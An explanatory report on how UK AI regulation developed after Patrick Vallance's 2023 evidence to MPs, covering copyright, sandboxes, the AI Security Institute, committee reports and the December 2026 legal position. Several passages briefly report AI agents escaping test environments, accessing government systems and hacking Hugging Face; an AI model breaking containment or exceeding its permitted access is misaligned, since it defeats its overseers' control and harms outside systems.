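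Rules on applications can still put some pressure on the developer. A hospital that has to prove its software is safe will ask the supplier for evidence, and the supplier will ask the developer. This works best when customers can easily switch suppliers. But few organisations supply foundation models, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted, so many customers may have to accept the terms they are offered.

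The department was wary of moving responsibility to developers. It thought that making them answer for too many of other people's uses would hamper innovation, but that putting liability on the wrong users could discourage them from adopting AI. As a middle way, DeepMind suggested to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that responsibility be divided according to where harm was most likely to arise and who could practically comply. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the department's recognition that foundation models might need different rules from applications in a single sector.

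Vallance's third concern, that AI might do things nobody expected, is harder still to address through rules on applications. A model can behave unexpectedly while its developer is still training or testing it, before it has any customers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have since broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The MPs on that committee identified controls on training and on developers' internal use of models as a gap in UK regulation. Calling testing an "application" would stretch the word to cover most of what developers do. In medicine, Vallance's own field, a company needs a regulator's permission to try a new drug on people, long before it can sell it.

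The best reply, drawn from his own evidence, is that the state may discover dangerous behaviour without restricting research if it can probe models and find their weaknesses. His advice also allows for stricter rules later. He objected to over-regulating inputs "at the moment", and wanted officials to learn enough to regulate well when the time came. On this reading, his rule about applications was a sensible starting point for 2023, not a permanent ban on regulating developers.

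For testing to work, testers need access to the models and someone needs the power to act on what they find. Vallance did not say who could make a company open its model to testers, or what should happen if the results were alarming. In July 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, told MPs that the first stages of safety testing might not need legislation, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. More than three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous activity as gaps.

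Vallance also did not say how to recognise the right time to regulate. The department's idea of requiring developers to report models over a certain size would have helped, because officials would have known who was building the most powerful systems and could have asked to test them. It would also have modestly regulated the technology's advance.

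## What became of his advice?

Ministers followed Vallance's advice not to legislate early. They built the national testing body he called for, although they had announced its forerunner before he spoke. They did not open his regulatory sandbox within six months or settle how copyright applies to AI training. As a minister, Vallance later promised a law covering the most powerful models. As of December 2026, the UK has no such law, and the government has set no timetable for one.

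### The Committee asked for an AI Bill

The MPs who heard Vallance wanted a new law sooner than he did. In its interim report of August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed the white paper as a first effort but thought it was "already risking falling behind" the technology. It asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session of Parliament starting that November. At a minimum, the bill would create the legal duty on regulators that the department had put off. With a general election coming, the committee thought a new law was unlikely before late 2025 if the UK missed that session. By then, the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard other countries followed.

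They also asked for a review of whether regulators had enough staff, money and legal powers. They reached much the same conclusion as Vallance about a pause in AI development, but because they doubted that anyone could make one happen, whereas he had worried about the UK falling behind.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 16 November 2023. Ministers wanted to learn more about the models and their risks "rather than rushing to legislate". A month later, Michelle Donelan told the MPs that there would be no AI bill before the election, though she accepted that "every Government will have to legislate eventually".

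In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed to review gaps in regulators' powers and gave regulators £10 million to build up their expertise. It also said it would legislate on the most capable general-purpose models only if existing safeguards were inadequate, officials had a targeted remedy, they doubted that all the companies would keep their voluntary commitments, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

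The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May, five weeks before the election. The MPs now asked for less than they had before. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved insufficient, to publish the criteria that would trigger a law, and to report on them every quarter. The £10 million for regulators addressed a shortage of skills and capacity that Vallance's review had warned about, but the MPs called it "clearly insufficient". Split equally among the 14 regulators that the government had asked for AI plans, it would come to about £714,000 each.

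### What happened to each proposal

The table gives the main promises and outcomes.

| Proposal | What ministers promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI sandbox run by several regulators | Accepted in March 2023, with a six-month target | Joint advice pilot in 2024, consultation on a sandbox in 2025 |
| Code of practice on copyright | By summer 2023 | Dropped in February 2024 |
| Data mining for any purpose | No promise | Proposed with an opt-out in December 2024, no longer preferred by March 2026 |
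| National ability to test models | £100 million, announced before the hearing | A testing institute since November 2023, without legal powers |
| International action | A summit, announced in June 2023 | Bletchley summit in November 2023, further agreement planned for 2027 |
| Retraining | No specific promise to Vallance | Official assessment and training target in January 2026 |

In its response to the Vallance review, HM Government (2023) said it accepted all nine recommendations, but some of its detailed commitments were weaker. For example, it agreed only in principle to new data protection guidance for AI services, because the regulator is independent, and it promised to consult on liability for satellites.

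Vallance urged ministers to bring forward a law on self-driving vehicles, and they did. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. It is a good example of regulating an application of AI. However, ministers had already committed to such a law, so Vallance deserves at most some credit for pressing them.

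The government said it would start work on the sandbox with regulators immediately. In a parliamentary answer in mid-2023, HM Treasury ministers could only point to four options in the white paper and promise more detail later. In April 2024 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance, opened a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. The hub gave firms joint advice on questions that involved more than one regulator, but it did not relax any rules or let firms test products on customers.

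Joint advice was not new either. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, four national health bodies, including the medicines regulator, had launched a shared AI advice service on 7 March 2023, and Vallance's review came out eight days later. In October 2025, 31 months after ministers accepted his sandbox proposal, the government consulted on a true sandbox, the "AI Growth Lab". This was much closer to what Vallance had proposed, but it was still at the consultation stage.

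The government described Vallance's copyright recommendation as accepted, but its response changed the policy. Instead of allowing data mining for any purpose, it promised a code under which an AI firm could expect a rights holder to offer it "a reasonable licence", so developers would still need permission. Ministers said they might legislate if the two sides could not agree. Rights holders and AI firms did not agree, and in February 2024 the government abandoned the code without legislating. The MPs recommended a licensing framework that May.

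The Labour government went back towards Vallance's approach. In December 2024 it proposed letting developers train on copyrighted material unless the rights holder opted out. Artists and publishers objected strongly, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to make developers disclose the works they had used. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only required ministers to publish reports on the subject. By March 2026 ministers no longer preferred the opt-out. Three years after Vallance's review, the "absolute clarification" he had called for at the hearing had still not come.

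**Testing.** The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce's first £100 million on 24 April 2023, nine days before Vallance told MPs that the UK needed a core national capability, so his evidence supported an existing plan. After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It has recruited more than a hundred technical experts and persuaded leading companies to let it test their models.

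The institute depends on AI companies for access to their models. In their final report, the MPs said it would be a major concern if reports that the institute was having trouble getting access to models before release were accurate. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model, hear about an accident or get a company to act on its findings.

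**International action.** Rishi Sunak announced the AI summit on 7 June 2023, five weeks after Katherine Fletcher had asked Vallance about an international conference on AI. Nothing in the Committee's reports links the two events. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, governments including China's signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and leading companies agreed to safety testing. Both commitments were voluntary. The MPs became more doubtful than Vallance about going further. In their final report, they thought a global system of AI governance might be neither realistic nor desirable, though they saw benefits in cooperation.

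The MPs repeated Vallance's advice to plan for AI's effect on jobs, and their final report called education the main way to respond. The government published its assessment of AI and the labour market in January 2026, nearly three years after the hearing. That month, ministers also set up a unit on the future of work and set a target of giving ten million workers AI training by 2030. Learning to use AI may help people keep their jobs, but it is not a plan for retraining those who lose them, such as the staff of a call centre that closes.

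### What he said as science minister

Vallance became science minister in July 2024, when Labour took office, and joined the House of Lords. In February 2025 he appeared again before the Committee, which Labour's Chi Onwurah now chaired. She asked how it felt to go from advising on policy to making it, and he replied that his new job was about making decisions. He was now speaking for a government, so his answers can't be read simply as his own opinions.

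Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member, complained that the government seemed to be regulating the technology rather than its use. "You do not regulate a wheel; you regulate the car," he said. Vallance did not dispute the principle but replied that the government was "regulating specifically on use", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript. He warned that "if you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them", and added that missing the right moment would also be a problem.

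He then made an exception that he had not made in 2023, saying the government would legislate on "the most cutting-edge frontier models", meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing these models in its 2024 manifesto, so the policy did not start with him. When Jon Pearce, a Labour member, asked how the bill was progressing, Vallance said the government was committed to it and would consult first. He could not give a timetable, and then said that "there is no Bill at the moment". When he left the post seventeen months later, the government still had not introduced a bill.

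His position had changed only slightly. A law on frontier models would apply to developers before anyone had chosen an application, so it went beyond his 2023 rule. But he did not propose limiting or licensing training, and he linked the planned law to testing, which he had wanted all along. He still thought most AI "should be regulated at the point of use".

His position on copyright changed a little more. His 2023 review had not offered rights holders control over training, but he now said the government wanted to give creative workers more control and make it possible to trace what a developer had used, while still giving AI firms access to training material. He repeated his distinction between copying a book and learning from many books how to write one.

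He was also more relaxed about differences between countries than he had been at the hearing, where he called for an international position. He said it would be "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke rules, but that rules usually diverge at first and then converge. His 2023 review had set out the same sequence.

As minister, Vallance also worked on one of the problems he had identified as an adviser. A new Regulatory Innovation Office would pay for training, share good practice and help regulators keep up with new technology, but leave decisions to them. The MPs' questions on AI that day covered regulation, security, competition and copyright, but not jobs, and he did not raise jobs in his answers.

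### Chair of the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department where Vallance had served. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported pressure on the new government to clarify its strategy and funding for AI and science. On 24 July, Burnham appointed Vallance to chair a new AI Taskforce.

The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) makes the taskforce responsible for directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy, particularly by spreading AI through public services and using it to increase growth. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who leads it and attends Cabinet. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to the same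 central office. The announcement did not put Vallance in charge of the institute or ask him to prepare an AI bill.

Burnham said he wanted AI "to power a new industrial revolution" that would bring growth to "every postcode". Vallance had also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in 2023, but as a warning about jobs. In his statement, Vallance spoke of transforming public services, driving growth and improving lives. He did not mention job losses or regulation, so he gave no sign that his views on either had changed since February 2025.

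### The law in December 2026

The UK has no general AI statute and still relies on the patchwork of existing laws that the white paper described. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November 2026 that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The closest bill before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services and extend them to data centres. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

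More than 70 MPs and peers want to go much further than regulation and have asked Burnham to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, that the government said this was not the right approach.

### The case for new statutes

Two committees argued for new law in the autumn of 2026, citing different harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, focuses on people already affected by AI. The committee's MPs and peers heard about prisoner profiling that fell disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people, and about software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. People often cannot challenge a decision about them because they do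 not know that an organisation used AI to make it. The members also found that powerful developers can pass liability on to the weaker organisations that use their systems. They called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more concerned with the most advanced models. Besides the missing powers to see models, control their training and stop dangerous activity, its MPs listed seven other gaps:

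- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- too few safeguards before a company releases a model that it cannot take back;
- inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. There is now a strong case for a law under the conditions the previous government set in February 2024, because companies' existing safeguards have failed in serious cases and the MPs have identified specific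 remedies that need legal powers.

### The government's case for its approach

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), has not ruled out legislation. On 23 September, he told Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, in a letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

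In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave the fullest argument for not relying on statutes alone. He pointed out that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Parliament responded in 1833 by creating factory inspectors. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would also rely on scientific expertise and on institutions such as the AI Security Institute. He promised that working people would never be left to bear the cost of the change, but did not say how the government would prevent this.

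His history also supports the other side. The Factory Act of 1833 gave inspectors the legal right to enter mills. The AI Security Institute has the expertise that Narayan values, but it has access only when a company allows it.

Burnham mainly argues that AI safety needs international agreement. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

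*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that the Prime Minister wants other countries to adopt: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He hopes to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" while the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. In its reply to the human rights committee ten days earlier, the government had stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

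There are reasonable objections to a broad AI bill drafted in a hurry. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and anyone can download some of them, so a British law could not control them all. Existing regulators also know their own fields better than a new AI regulator would at first.

These objections are weaker against a short bill that gives the AI Security Institute access to models and requires companies operating in the UK to report serious incidents. Both measures would put Burnham's principles into practice, and neither has to wait for the G20. He hopes to agree the compact at the summit in November 2027, four and a half years after Vallance's evidence, but accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards sooner.
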